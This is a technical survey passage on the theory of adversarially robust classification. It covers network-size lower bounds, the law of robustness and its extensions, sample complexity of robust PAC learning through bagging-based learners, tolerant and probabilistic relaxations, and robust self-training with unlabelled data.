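Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, proposed that robust classifiers may have to be more complex than ordinary ones. If so, training could fail because the networks in use are too simple to be robust, however much data and computation are available.

One of Nakkiran's examples is close to the Bernoulli model of Schmidt and colleagues, in which linear classifiers fail under attack and thresholding repairs them. Nakkiran uses it to study the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Suppose that each coordinate agrees with the label 51% of the time and the attacker may change it by ½. A classifier that reads one coordinate is wrong 49% of the time with or without an attack. One that adds up 10,000 coordinates has a standard error of only 2.3%, but its robust accuracy is practically zero. For all classifiers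 that add up some subset of the coordinates, Nakkiran proves that

robust error + (standard error)^γ ≥ 1

for some constant γ > 0. Within this class, then, better standard accuracy comes at the expense of robustness, yet the thresholded classifier is good at both. An observed trade-off between accuracy and robustness may therefore come from the architecture and not from the task.

Thresholding requires little extra computation, so Nakkiran also uses the tiny-feature construction with a labelling φ that no program can compute noticeably better than chance in less than exponential time. A random φ has this property. An ordinary classifier can read the label from one number, but a robust one must compute φ. In a fuller version, each coordinate on its own is uniform between 0 and 1, and the label shows only in small differences between paired coordinates, so the revealing feature does not stand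 out by its size.

The classifier must grow because a small network cannot represent every possible labelling. A network of fixed architecture with P parameters of 32 bits each can represent at most 2^(32P) functions, but the 27-dimensional example has 2^(2²⁶) possible labellings. Representing all of them takes at least 2²⁶/32, or about 2.1 million, parameters. Allowing errors on 10% of the corners halves this minimum. With 100 large features instead of 26, representing every labelling without errors takes at least about 4 × 10²⁸ parameters.

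Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, turned this into a theorem about networks with real-valued parameters. The networks use the ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero. The construction uses a grid of K^(d−1) points instead of corners. An arbitrary function φ labels each point, and the label determines whether the point's last coordinate is slightly above or slightly below ½. Examples with different labels are at least 1/K apart, and a flat boundary separates the two classes. An efficient algorithm can learn such a boundary with standard (non-adversarial) error at most β from on the order of d/β² examples.

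The attacker moves the last coordinate to ½. If networks with M parameters could still classify robustly for every φ, Li and colleagues could embed them all in one larger network with order M³ parameters, which would be able to produce nearly every labelling of the grid. Its VC dimension would have to be at least a fixed fraction of K^(d−1). But the VC dimension of a ReLU network grows at most polynomially with its size, so M must be at least of order

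K^((d−1)/6)

For some φ, smaller networks have a robust error above a fixed positive constant if the distribution puts non-negligible probability on every part of the grid. With K = 2 and d = 3,072, the bound is on the order of 10¹⁵⁴ parameters. It holds however small the attack radius is, because the last coordinate can be arbitrarily close to ½. It also holds for any other type of model whose VC dimension is at most polynomial in the number of parameters.

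### Fitting the training set robustly is much cheaper

The exponential network size requirement applies to robustness on new inputs. For N training examples whose classes are well separated, Li and colleagues show that a ReLU network with about N·d parameters can label every example correctly under all permitted changes. Adding parameters can therefore bring robust training error to zero long before the network is large enough for low robust test error.

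Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, studied how the network size needed to fit training examples robustly depends on the attack radius. Let N be the number of training examples, d the input dimension, and ρ the radius as a fraction of half the smallest Euclidean distance between training examples with different labels. Robustness is impossible for ρ above 1. If ρ is at most 1/(5N√d), about √N parameters are enough, ignoring logarithmic factors, which is the same number that ordinary memorisation needs. But for a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, this covers only values of ρ below about one in 14 million. For larger ρ, some datasets require a first layer with at least ρ²·min(N − 1, d) neurons. At ρ = ½, this is 768 neurons and about 2.4 million weights for images the size of CIFAR-10's, and ordinary image networks are often larger.

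### The law of robustness

A better-known result about network size concerns smoothness. The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the largest ratio between a change in its output and the change in input that causes it. If f outputs the correct label, +1 or −1, at a training example and has Lipschitz constant L, then no change shorter than 1/L can flip the sign of its output. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a function with p parameters that fits n noisy examples in d dimensions must satisfy, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

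L ≥ (ε/σ) · √(nd/p)

Here σ² is the average variance of the label given the input, and ε is how far the mean squared training error lies below σ². Fitting the data takes about n parameters, but also keeping L constant takes about nd. If n = 50,000, d = 3,072, the inputs have length about 1 and ε/σ is of order 1, the formula gives an L of about 55 for 50,000 parameters, 10 for 1.5 million and 1 for 154 million.

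The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any function with Lipschitz constant L stays within order L/√d of its average on almost all inputs. High-dimensional Gaussians and uniform distributions on spheres and cubes satisfy it, and so can mixtures of such distributions.
- The labels are noisy, and the function fits them more closely than the noise level allows for new data.
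- The parameters are at most polynomially large, and a small change in them changes the function only slightly.

The proof is short for exact fits to random labels of +1 and −1. By isoperimetry, either the set where a fixed f equals +1 or the set where it equals −1 has probability at most about exp(−d/L²). So f fits all n labels with probability at most about exp(−nd/L²). A class with p bounded parameters behaves like a collection of about e^p functions, ignoring logarithms. The chance that any of them fits is at most about exp(p − nd/L²), which is negligible unless L is at least of order √(nd/p).

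The bound is tight. Bubeck and Sellke show this by placing a smooth bump of radius 1 at every training example, with height equal to its label. The function fits the training data perfectly with a constant L, and storing the examples takes n(d + 1) numbers. But random points on a high-dimensional sphere are about 1.4 apart, so the function equals zero at almost all new inputs and does not predict their labels. Fitting the training data smoothly therefore does not guarantee low robust error on new data.

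### How far the law depends on its assumptions

Without the noise assumption, there is no lower bound, because the class might contain a smooth function that is always correct. The hypercube task has no label noise, and it requires a larger network only because φ is complex. Bubeck and Sellke also point out that a learner could avoid the lower bound by stopping training once its error reaches the noise level.

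The limit on parameter size is necessary for networks with three or more layers. Bubeck and Sellke construct a three-layer network in which one adjustable parameter, if allowed to be large enough, selects a reasonably smooth function that fits at least three quarters of the random labels. But for two-layer networks, Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, proved that a network with m neurons needs a Lipschitz constant L of at least order √(n/m), up to one logarithmic factor, however large its weights are. This matches the general law, since such a network has about md parameters. The proof covers ReLU and other piecewise-linear activations. Each neuron adds a crease to the function, creases in different places cannot cancel, and the function's slope cannot change by more than 2L at any crease. The same function can therefore be written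 with bounded weights.

The factor d comes from assuming isoperimetry. In *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022) dropped this assumption and got a bound of order √(n/p) for inputs in a bounded region, which no longer rules out a smooth fit with about n parameters. They also proved a bound of order n^(1/d) that does not depend on the number of parameters. For n = 50,000, this second bound is too small to matter, at 1.004 for d = 3,072 and about 1.5 for d = 28.

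*Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) proves that the law holds at its full rate under weaker conditions. The inputs may have heavier tails than isoperimetry permits, come from a mixture of unequal components, or depend on one another as successive states of a Markov chain, and the function may have several outputs. Peter also gives explicit constants, but with them the theorem guarantees little at realistic sizes. The square root is multiplied by ε/512, so for n = 50,000 and d = 3,072 the proven bound exceeds 1 only for networks with fewer than about 150 parameters. Peter did not try to optimise the constants, but until someone improves them greatly, the law describes scaling and cannot be used to make predictions about a particular network.

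Bubeck and Sellke made such forecasts but called them highly speculative. MNIST has 60,000 training images, and multiplying by an assumed effective dimension of 15 to 150 gives an nd between about one and ten million. In experiments by Aleksander Madry and colleagues, robust accuracy on MNIST jumped from about 10% to 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. For ImageNet, a collection of 14 million photographs, Bubeck and Sellke assumed an effective dimension in the thousands and predicted that robust networks would need 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters, at a time when robustly trained networks had 10⁸ to 10⁹. They also cite an estimate of about 40 for the dimension, which would put nd at 560 million, within the range of the networks that already existed. For CIFAR-10, a dimension of 28 gives an nd of only 1.4 million. The law supports the view that today's networks are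 too small only if the effective dimension of images is much higher than these estimates.

Making a network larger may also fail to make it robust. Peter cites work by Bombari and colleagues on random-feature models, in which training adjusts only the last layer of a network. By their measure, these models are not robust no matter how many parameters they have.

### From smooth fits to robust test error

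The Lipschitz constant is an awkward measure for classifiers, since multiplying all of a network's scores by ten multiplies L by ten without changing a single prediction. von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, replaced it with class stability S, the average distance from an input to the nearest input that gets a different prediction. They assume isoperimetry and a class in which even the best classifier has some error. Any classifier in the class that fits the training data clearly better than this must then satisfy, when d is large and p is at least n,

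S ≤ constant · √(p/(nd))

With about n parameters, the average distance to the boundary is thus at most of order 1/√d, and a constant distance again requires about nd parameters. Von Berg and colleagues also trained networks of different widths on MNIST and CIFAR-10 until they fitted at least 99% of the training examples. Stability rose with width and followed the same trend as test accuracy. But the fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 had a test accuracy of only about 50%, so the experiment provides little evidence about strong classifiers. Stability also depends only on changes of prediction, so a classifier can be stable and wrong.

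Bubeck and Sellke left the relation between their law and robust error on new data as an open problem. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) connects the two directly for squared loss. Suppose a function with Lipschitz constant L fits noisy training labels exactly, and the attacker can move inputs by up to r. Its robust training loss is at most (Lr)², because the output moves by at most Lr. Its robust test loss is at least σ², the variance of the label noise, because no function can predict the noise in new labels. With σ² = 0.1 and Lr = 0.1, the training loss is at most 0.01 and the test loss is at least 0.1. A model that fits noise smoothly therefore looks more robust on the training data than it is on new data.

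More and colleagues use this gap to derive a lower bound on L of order n^(1/d), the same order that Wu, Huang and Zhang found. For functions with small loss, their bound also depends on the attack radius. Their argument does not involve the number of parameters, so it does not establish how large a network must be for low robust test error. Li and colleagues' theorem addresses that question directly, but only for an arbitrary labelling.

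### What kind of structure lowers the cost

Yang and colleagues measured separation between classes in real image collections, but Li and colleagues prove that if separation is the only assumption, even ordinary classification can require exponentially large networks. Since networks of moderate size classify photographs accurately, photographs must have some further structure, which may also help robust classifiers.

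Low intrinsic dimension helps more. If the data lie on a sufficiently regular k-dimensional surface, Li and colleagues show that a network of size exponential in about k·log d is enough for zero robust error. Their definition only allows altered inputs on the same surface, but real attackers need not stay on it. They also prove that some separated classes require a network of size exponential in k, although the theorem does not require those classes to be easy for an ordinary classifier. Low dimension alone does not make robust learning easy. The hypercube for which a million examples are too few has 27 dimensions, about as many as Prach and Lampert estimate for CIFAR-10.

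The decisive assumption is that φ is arbitrary. Neighbouring corners have unrelated labels, no rule summarises them, and writing φ down for d = 27 takes 67 million bits. Nakkiran concedes that a labelling this hard is unlikely to appear in nature and suggests one that is hard only for the networks in use. The data requirement falls quickly once φ has some regularity. If φ is one of M known candidates, a learner can pick any candidate that agrees with the training data and round its inputs. A candidate that is wrong on more than 1% of corners survives n examples with probability at most 0.99ⁿ, so

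n = 100 · (ln M + ln 100)

examples give 99% robust accuracy with a probability of at least 99%. Suppose that the label depends on only five of the 26 large features, though the learner does not know which five or how. There are then about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ candidates, and about 3,800 examples are enough, compared with 263 million for an arbitrary φ. The classifier also becomes small, since it needs only a table of 32 entries.

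CIFAR-10 contains small features that are useful only to ordinary classifiers, so the open question for images is how regular the labels are as a function of the large features. A short description of φ keeps the number of examples low in any dimension, but it does not guarantee that an efficient algorithm can find φ. Proofs of computational hardness combine the same tiny feature with labellings that have short descriptions but are hard to find.

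## The worst-case data cost over all distributions

Robustness needs many extra examples on the Gaussian and hypercube tasks, but each task uses a particular distribution. Distribution-free theory instead fixes a class of classifiers and bounds the number of examples that is enough for every distribution and every perturbation set. For ordinary learning, this number depends on the VC dimension d of the class and is of order d/ε in the realizable setting. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) proved that a finite VC dimension is enough for robust learning too, but its bound could grow exponentially with d. It also showed that RERM can fail however much data it has. In August 2026, Montasser's *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* replaced the exponential bound with a linear one. In September,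 Hanneke and Shaeiri proved that robust and ordinary learning need the same number of examples in the worst case, up to constant factors, in both the realizable and the agnostic setting.

### A simple class that defeats RERM

Montasser and colleagues constructed a class of VC dimension 1 that no proper learner can learn robustly. A version of it for 100 training examples looks like this:

- There are 300 inputs, so far apart that their perturbation sets do not overlap. The correct label of each is 1.
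- Every classifier in the class has 100 weak spots among these inputs. The perturbation set of each weak spot contains one point, other than the input itself, that the classifier labels 0. The classifier labels everything else 1.
- The class contains one classifier for every choice of 100 weak spots, and no two classifiers label the same point 0.

The VC dimension is 1 because the class cannot label two points in all four ways. That would require one classifier that labels both points 0 and another that labels only the first point 0, but no two classifiers label the same point 0.

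Ordinary learning is trivial here, because every member of the class labels all 300 inputs correctly. For robust learning, suppose the data are uniform over 200 of the inputs and the learner does not know which 200. The classifier whose weak spots are the other 100 inputs has zero robust error, so the task is realizable. A sample of 100 examples contains about 79 different inputs, and RERM picks a classifier with no weak spots among them. Of the 221 unseen inputs, 121 can occur in the data, but the sample does not show which. On average, about 55 of the 100 weak spots therefore fall on inputs that can occur, so the robust error is about 27%. No other proper learner can do better, since every member of the class has 100 weak spots.

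A learner with more data would solve this version of the task, so Montasser and colleagues combined versions for every sample size n, each with its own 3n inputs, into one class that still has VC dimension 1. For every proper learner and every n, there is a realizable distribution on which the learner's robust error from n samples exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

RERM fails because the attacker chooses the altered input after seeing the classifier. The VC dimension limits the patterns of errors that a class can produce on a fixed set of points. In the example, different classifiers err at different points, and the class's robust errors can form any pattern on a given group of 100 inputs. For RERM, the class therefore behaves as if its VC dimension were at least 100.

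If every perturbation set has at most k members, this effect is limited, and RERM needs only about log k times as many examples as the ordinary bound requires. That factor can still be large. For CIFAR-10 at the usual perturbation budget, each of an image's 3,072 numbers can take up to 17 values, which makes log₂ k about 12,600.

The task is easy for an improper learner, which can output the classifier that labels everything 1. This classifier is perfectly robust but does not belong to the class. It is the majority vote of any three members of the class, because at most one of them labels any given point 0.

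### The improper learner of 2019

Montasser and colleagues used majority votes to learn every class of finite VC dimension. Their learner takes n examples and works in four steps:

1. Run RERM on every subset of a certain size, which is a constant times d, and keep all the resulting classifiers.
2. Add every permitted perturbation of every training example to the training set, with the original label. This may produce infinitely many points, so group together those that the classifiers from step 1 all label alike, and keep one point per group.
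3. Apply boosting. Put weights on the remaining points, find a classifier from step 1 whose weighted error is below 1/3, increase the weight of the points it mislabels, and repeat until the majority vote of the chosen classifiers is correct on every point.
4. Select a small number of the chosen classifiers, of order d*, whose majority vote is still correct everywhere.

Here d* is the dual VC dimension, the size of the largest set of classifiers in the class whose labels form every possible combination as the input varies. A random selection of at least order d* classifiers gives nearly the same vote shares as the full set at every input simultaneously.

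The proof that the result works on new data relies on compression. Each selected classifier depends on about d training examples, so the final vote depends on only k examples, where k is of order d·d*. If a vote built from k of the n examples makes no robust error on the sample, then with probability at least 1 − δ its robust error on new data is at most

( k ln n + ln(1/δ) ) / (n − k)

This argument counts the ways to choose k examples and never counts error patterns, so it avoids the problem that defeats RERM.

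The resulting sample complexity is of order d·d*/ε, up to a logarithmic factor. For halfspaces, which are classifiers with a flat boundary, d* equals d, so the bound is quadratic in d. In general, d* can be as large as 2^(d+1) − 1, so for d = 11 the product d·d* can reach about 45,000. The learner also needs on the order of n^d calls to RERM, or about 10⁴⁵ for d = 11 and n = 13,200. Montasser and colleagues left open whether a linear dependence on d was possible.

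### Why a vote of RERMs succeeds where one fails

Montasser answered that question with bagging, a method from the 1990s that trains the same learner on many random resamples of the data and takes a majority vote. The robust version repeats three steps:

1. Pick a random number t between n/4 and n − 1.
2. Draw t examples, with replacement, from the first t training examples.
3. Run RERM on them.

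After on the order of d* + log(1/δ) repetitions, the majority vote has a robust error of order (d + log(1/δ))/n with probability at least 1 − δ.

The proof compares two averages over RERMs f trained on random samples. The expected robust error of a single RERM is

average over (x, y) of [ average over f of ( max over z in U(x) of 1{ f(z) ≠ y } ) ]

where 1{…} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The attacker can choose a different z for each f, and this average can stay large with any amount of data. An attacker who faces a majority vote must find one z that fools at least half of the RERMs, so the relevant average is

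average over (x, y) of [ max over z in U(x) of ( average over f of 1{ f(z) ≠ y } ) ]

The bound starts by fixing one perturbation φ(x) for every x before any training data is drawn. In the realizable setting, RERM labels every perturbation of its training examples correctly, including φ(x). It therefore makes no training errors on the inputs φ(x), so ordinary VC theory limits its expected error on them to order d/n, up to a logarithm. This holds for every fixed φ, including the one that picks, for each x, the perturbation on which the largest share of RERMs fail. Montasser removes the logarithm by bounding the average square of that share. In the class with weak spots, a single RERM has many weak spots, but the vote has none because they are at different points for different RERMs.

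### Binomial bagging

Hanneke and Shaeiri reached the same bound independently, with a different form of bagging and a short counting proof. Given n training examples, their learner runs RERM on every one of the 2ⁿ subsets A, which yields a classifier h_A for each. It then computes the score

b(x) = share of the classifiers h_A that label x as 1

and outputs 1 if b(x) is at least ½. This is equivalent to tossing a fair coin for each example to decide whether to keep it. The number of examples kept then follows a binomial distribution, which gives the method its name.

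**Leave-one-out errors.** The proof for the realizable setting removes one example i at a time, applies binomial bagging to the other n − 1, and checks whether the resulting vote is robust on the missing example. Let q be the number of examples on which it is not. Hanneke and Shaeiri prove that

q ≤ 60d

for every sample that some member of the class labels robustly. A new test example comes from the same distribution as the training examples, so it is equally likely to be any of the n + 1 examples in the combined set. The expected robust error after training on n examples is therefore at most 60d/(n + 1).

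**Fixed witnesses.** For each of the q errors, choose one input zᵢ in U(xᵢ) that the vote without example i mislabels. These q witnesses stay fixed for the rest of the proof, so the VC dimension once more limits the possible error patterns. By a standard result, Sauer's lemma, the members of the class can produce at most

M = C(q, 0) + C(q, 1) + … + C(q, d)

patterns of errors on the witnesses, where C(q, j) is the number of ways to choose j of them. One further fact connects the patterns to the subsets. If A contains example i, then h_A labels zᵢ correctly, because RERM makes no robust errors on its training examples. So h_A can mislabel zᵢ only if A omits example i.

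**Many subsets make many errors.** Half of all subsets omit example i, and their classifiers are the ones that vote when example i is missing. Since that vote is wrong at zᵢ, at least half of these classifiers mislabel zᵢ. At least a quarter of all subsets therefore yield a classifier that mislabels zᵢ, and the average classifier mislabels at least q/4 of the witnesses. Let g be the share of classifiers that mislabel at least q/5 of them. No classifier mislabels more than q, so

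q/4 ≤ g·q + (1 − g)·q/5

which gives g ≥ 1/16.

**No single pattern can be common.** The subsets in this group produce at most M error patterns, so at least one pattern arises from a share of 1/(16M) or more of all subsets. That pattern contains at least q/5 errors, and every subset that produces it must omit all the corresponding examples. At most a share 2^(−q/5) of all subsets do so. Therefore

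2^(q/5) ≤ 16M

For fixed d, the left side grows exponentially with q and the right side only polynomially, so q cannot be large. Hanneke and Shaeiri use the standard estimate M ≤ (eq/d)^d to obtain q ≤ 60d.

### Halfspaces with VC dimension 11

Halfspaces in ten dimensions have a VC dimension of 11, so the bound allows at most 660 leave-one-out errors, whatever the sample size. If there were 700, at least 1/16 of the subsets would yield classifiers that mislabel 140 or more of the witnesses. Halfspaces can produce at most about 2⁷⁹ error patterns on 700 points, so at least 2⁻⁸³ of all subsets would have to produce the same one of these patterns. Those subsets would all have to omit the same 140 examples, but only 2⁻¹⁴⁰ of all subsets do, which is a contradiction.

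The expected robust error is at most 5% with about 13,200 examples, when 660/(n + 1) falls to 0.05. Solving 2^(q/5) ≤ 16M numerically for d = 11, without the estimate for M, gives q ≤ 359 and reduces the number of examples needed to about 7,200. Neither figure depends on the attacker's budget. The perturbation sets can have any size and shape, as long as some halfspace is perfectly robust to them.

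For ordinary learning, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Learning*, describe a method from 1994 whose average leave-one-out error is at most d/n, which guarantees an expected error of 5% with about 220 examples. Two guarantees that are "equal up to constants" can therefore still differ by a factor of about 30 to 60, as they do in this case. The true requirements may be much closer, because both figures are only upper bounds.

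### High probability and imperfect classes

An algorithm with a bound on its expected error can still occasionally produce a very bad classifier. To obtain a guarantee that holds with probability 1 − δ, Hanneke and Shaeiri apply binomial bagging to the first t examples for every t from n/4 to n − 1 and take a majority vote of the resulting classifiers. If the vote fails on an example, at least half of the classifiers fail on it, so the vote's robust error is at most twice their average robust error.

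In the agnostic setting, such a factor of two is too costly. If the best classifier in the class has a robust error of 10%, the learner has to come close to 10%, and a guarantee of 20% is not enough. Hanneke and Shaeiri therefore keep the scores and learn where to put the threshold. One third of the sample is the starting point for the scores, which they average over prefixes that grow to two thirds of the sample. They use the remaining third to choose the threshold with the fewest robust errors. If R* is the lowest robust error in the class, the learner's robust error is at most

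R* + C · ( √( R*·(d + log(1/δ)) / n ) + (d + log(1/δ)) / n )

for some constant C. When R* is close to zero, the excess error falls at the fast realizable rate of 1/n. Otherwise it falls at the usual agnostic rate of 1/√n.

No learner can improve on these rates in the worst case. A perturbation set that contains only x itself turns the robust problem into the ordinary one, for which matching lower bounds are known. The three results compare as follows, leaving out terms in log(1/δ):

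| Result | Examples, realizable | Examples, agnostic | RERM calls, realizable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montasser and colleagues, 2019 | d·d*/ε, with a log factor | d·d*/ε², with log factors | order n^d |
| Montasser, 2026 | d/ε | d/ε², with log factors | order d* |
| Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026 | d/ε | d/ε² | 2ᵗ for a prefix of length t, or about d* + log n with random subsets |

All three learners are improper. Hanneke and Shaeiri show that binomial bagging can also produce a proper learner if the class has a finite projection number k, meaning that for any collection of members, some member of the class agrees with their majority vote wherever fewer than 1/k of them dissent. The sample complexity is then of order k·d·log(k)/ε. The combined form of the class with weak spots has no finite projection number, since no proper learner succeeds on it.

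### The number of RERM calls

Running RERM on all 2ⁿ subsets is impossible in practice, but on the order of d* randomly chosen subsets are enough, for the same reason as in step 4 of the 2019 learner. For halfspaces with d = 11, this is a small multiple of 11. The calls do not depend on one another, so a learner can make them in parallel, whereas boosting has to make its choices in sequence.

For classes with a large d*, the number of RERM calls can still be exponential in d. Montasser proved that for every d, there are classes with d* = 2^(d+1) − 1 on which any learner that makes fewer than d* RERM calls can have robust error above 20% with probability at least 1/3, no matter how many training examples it has. In ordinary learning, a majority vote of just three empirical risk minimizers achieves the optimal rate.

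The case d = 1, where d* = 3, shows why two calls are too few. In the class used here, each point has a base label, 0 or 1. At most one classifier assigns the point the opposite label, and all the others assign the base label. For an example with label y, the attacker can choose among many points with base label y. One classifier, the target, assigns the base label to all of these points, so it has zero robust error. The class is so large that many other classifiers also fit the training data, and RERM is unlikely to return the target.

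Suppose that the two calls return classifiers f₁ and f₂. Two points then cause trouble:

| Point | Base label | Exception | f₁ | f₂ | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 1 | f₁ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| v | 0 | f₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Both returned classifiers treat u and v alike, although the correct labels differ. Montasser's construction repeats the set of points in many separate blocks and shuffles each block independently, so the learner cannot distinguish u from v on a new block. The attacker presents u when the label is 1 and v when it is 0, and the learner errs about half the time. More training data does not help, because nearly every test example comes from a block absent from the sample.

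A third classifier fixes this because at most one of the three is an exception at any point, so their majority vote always equals the base label. For larger d, each point can have up to 2^d − 1 exceptions. An attacker can find a pair like u and v for any d* − 1 returned classifiers, but a majority vote of d* different classifiers is always correct. With d = 11, even 4,094 calls may not be enough.

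In this model, the extra worst-case burden of robustness is therefore computational. The lower bound applies to learners that can access the class only through RERM, so a learner that can examine the class directly might avoid it. Many natural classes also have a moderate d*, which equals d for halfspaces and is polynomial in d for feed-forward networks with threshold activations. Even for these classes, the theorem counts each RERM call as one step, although a single call may be intractable.

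### Particular attackers and weaker goals

The bound of order d/ε is for the worst perturbation sets, and learning may take far fewer examples against a particular attacker. Montasser and colleagues (2022) give an extreme example in which the attacker can replace any input with any other. Only the two constant classifiers can be robust, and one example is enough to choose between them, even if the class has infinite VC dimension. In a milder example, linear classifiers use infinitely many features and the attacker can change all but k of them. The learner can ignore the features the attacker can change, so it needs only on the order of k examples.

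For each pair of a class and an attacker, the same paper defines a dimension that determines the robust sample complexity up to logarithmic factors. Montasser's theorem implies that this dimension is at most of order d, as the 2022 paper conjectured.

The 2022 paper also has a negative result about local learners, which have access to the perturbation sets of only their own training examples. On one task, every local learner fails with any given number of examples, while a learner with access to all the perturbation sets needs none. Adversarial training and both forms of bagging are local. The result does not contradict the 2026 theorems, because the class in that task has infinite VC dimension.

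Before 2026, researchers had also tried to reduce the data needed by relaxing the goal. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance* (2022) compares the learner's robust error at radius r with the best robust error in the class at a slightly larger radius, (1 + γ)r. *Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance* (2022) defines the tolerance as a fixed distance around each perturbation set. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2025) shows that proper learners can still fail at VC dimension 1, but that a small correction to RERM is enough in the realizable setting. The corrected learner runs RERM once at the larger radius, then gives each input the resulting classifier's majority label over a small ball around that input. In the class with weak spots, this removes every error because the weak spots are isolated points, which have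 no volume.

The sample bound of Ashtiani and colleagues is linear in d but also grows with the number of input dimensions. For 3,072 dimensions and γ = 0.1, the additional factor is about 7,400, ignoring constants. Bagging eliminates this factor and needs no tolerance, but the tolerant learner needs only one RERM call.

Another relaxation permits rare failures. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) counts an error only if the classifier mislabels more than a share ρ of an input's perturbations. On some problems, this requires no more data than ordinary learning, even for very small ρ. But Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2022), in *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness*, prove that for every ρ below 1 there is a class of VC dimension 1 that no proper learner can learn in this sense. This happens because of the sharp cutoff at ρ. If the penalty instead changes gradually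 with the share of mislabelled perturbations, minimising it on the training set is enough to learn any class of finite VC dimension.

### How the theorems fit with the known gaps

Robust and ordinary learning can have the same worst-case data requirement but need very different amounts of data on a particular distribution, as they do on the Gaussian task. For linear classifiers in 10⁸ dimensions, the worst-case requirement for 1% error is of order 10¹⁰ examples, with or without an attacker. The Gaussian task needs far fewer, with one example for ordinary learning and about 217 for robust learning. Montasser and colleagues noted in 2019 that learning on a specific distribution follows less regular rules, and that minimising training error is not always optimal there, even without an attacker.

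The theorems limit how large such a gap can be. When some linear classifier is almost perfectly robust, robust learning needs at most order d/ε examples, and ordinary learning needs at least one. A gap proportional to the square root of the number of dimensions is well within this limit, but an exponential gap is impossible for linear classifiers on such data.

The hypercube task has an exponential gap because its two learners use different classes. With 27 coordinates, an ordinary learner can choose among 54 classifiers, each of which outputs the sign of one coordinate or its opposite. A class of 54 classifiers cannot label six points in all 64 ways, so its VC dimension is at most 5. The 2026 theorems apply to this class and guarantee a robust error close to the best in it, but for a typical labelling of the corners, that best error is about 50%. A class with a robust classifier for every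 labelling has a VC dimension of at least 67 million. Within either class, robust and ordinary learning need the same amount of data in the worst case, up to constants, so the gap arises only because robust learning needs the larger class.

Hanneke and Shaeiri's result compares robust and ordinary learning for neural networks of one architecture. It does not imply that an architecture large enough for accuracy is also large enough for robustness. If robustness requires a larger network, d increases, and so does the bound on the number of examples.

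The guarantees are also too weak to explain results on real images. For a two-class task with 50,000 training images, as many as CIFAR-10 has, the bound of 60d/(n + 1) guarantees at most 5% robust error only for classes with a VC dimension of 41 or less. The ordinary bound of d/n allows a VC dimension of about 2,500, still far below that of modern image networks. Photographs are evidently much easier to learn from than the worst-case distribution, but a distribution-free theorem cannot show how much of that advantage remains under attack.

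## Whether unlabelled data can meet the extra need

The sample complexities so far count labelled examples, but much of what a robust learner needs to know concerns the inputs alone. For any classifier f,

robust error ≤ standard error + Pr[ there is a z in U(x) with f(z) ≠ f(x) ]

The last term, the classifier's instability, does not contain the label y, so a learner can estimate and reduce it using unlabelled inputs. In the one-dimensional example with data on 0 to 4 and 6 to 10, a learner can estimate from an unlabelled sample that the attacker can push about 5% of inputs across a threshold of 5.4 and none across a threshold of 5. The learner still needs some labels, because a threshold of −2 also has zero instability but misclassifies half the inputs.

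On real images, instability accounts for most of the robust error. Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, cite an adversarially trained network with 87% standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 but only 46% robust accuracy. Of its 54 points of robust error, 13 occur without an attack and the other 41 come from predictions that change under attack. The network was almost perfectly robust on its training images, so its predictions were unstable mainly on new images.

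### Robust self-training

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, turned this observation into a procedure with three steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled examples.
2. Use it to label the unlabelled inputs. These guesses are called pseudo-labels.
3. Train a new classifier robustly on both sets, with a weight that sets how much the pseudo-labelled examples count.

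The first classifier does not have to be robust, because it only labels unaltered inputs. The loss in step 3 is

−log p(y | x) + β · [ max over z in U(x) of KL( p(· | x) ‖ p(· | z) ) ]

where p(y | x) is the probability that the network assigns to label y, and the KL divergence measures how far the attacker can shift the network's probabilities. Only the first term uses the label, so a wrong pseudo-label does not affect the stability term directly.

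Self-training is a much older method, but it usually trains the second classifier in the ordinary way. When Carmon and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, the network had 96.4% standard accuracy and 0% robust accuracy.

### One label in the Gaussian model

In the Gaussian model, one labelled example already gives an accurate classifier, which can then supply the pseudo-labels. The learner multiplies each unlabelled input by its pseudo-label and averages the results, which gives the weights

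w = aθ + noise, where a = share of correct pseudo-labels − share of wrong ones

A wrong pseudo-label turns a noisy copy of θ into a noisy copy of −θ. In high dimensions, such errors shrink the signal but hardly change its direction. If they shrink it to a fraction a of its original size, the learner can make up for them by using 1/a² times as many examples.

In the worked example with d = 10⁸ and ε = 0.5, the classifier built from one labelled example mislabels 1% of inputs, so a is 0.98 and 1/a² is about 1.04. The plain average needed about 890 labelled examples to reach 1% robust error. Self-training needs one labelled example and about 930 unlabelled ones to reach the same error. If the first classifier mislabelled a third of inputs, 1/a² would be 9, and self-training would need about 8,000 unlabelled examples.

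Carmon and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose the noise is such that n₀ labelled examples give a standard error of at most 1/3. Supervised learning then reaches 0.1% robust error with 4ε²√(d·n₀) labelled examples, while self-training needs n₀ labelled and 288ε²√(d·n₀) unlabelled examples. Much of the difference between 4 and 288 comes from the proof, which uses only the bound a ≥ 1/6.

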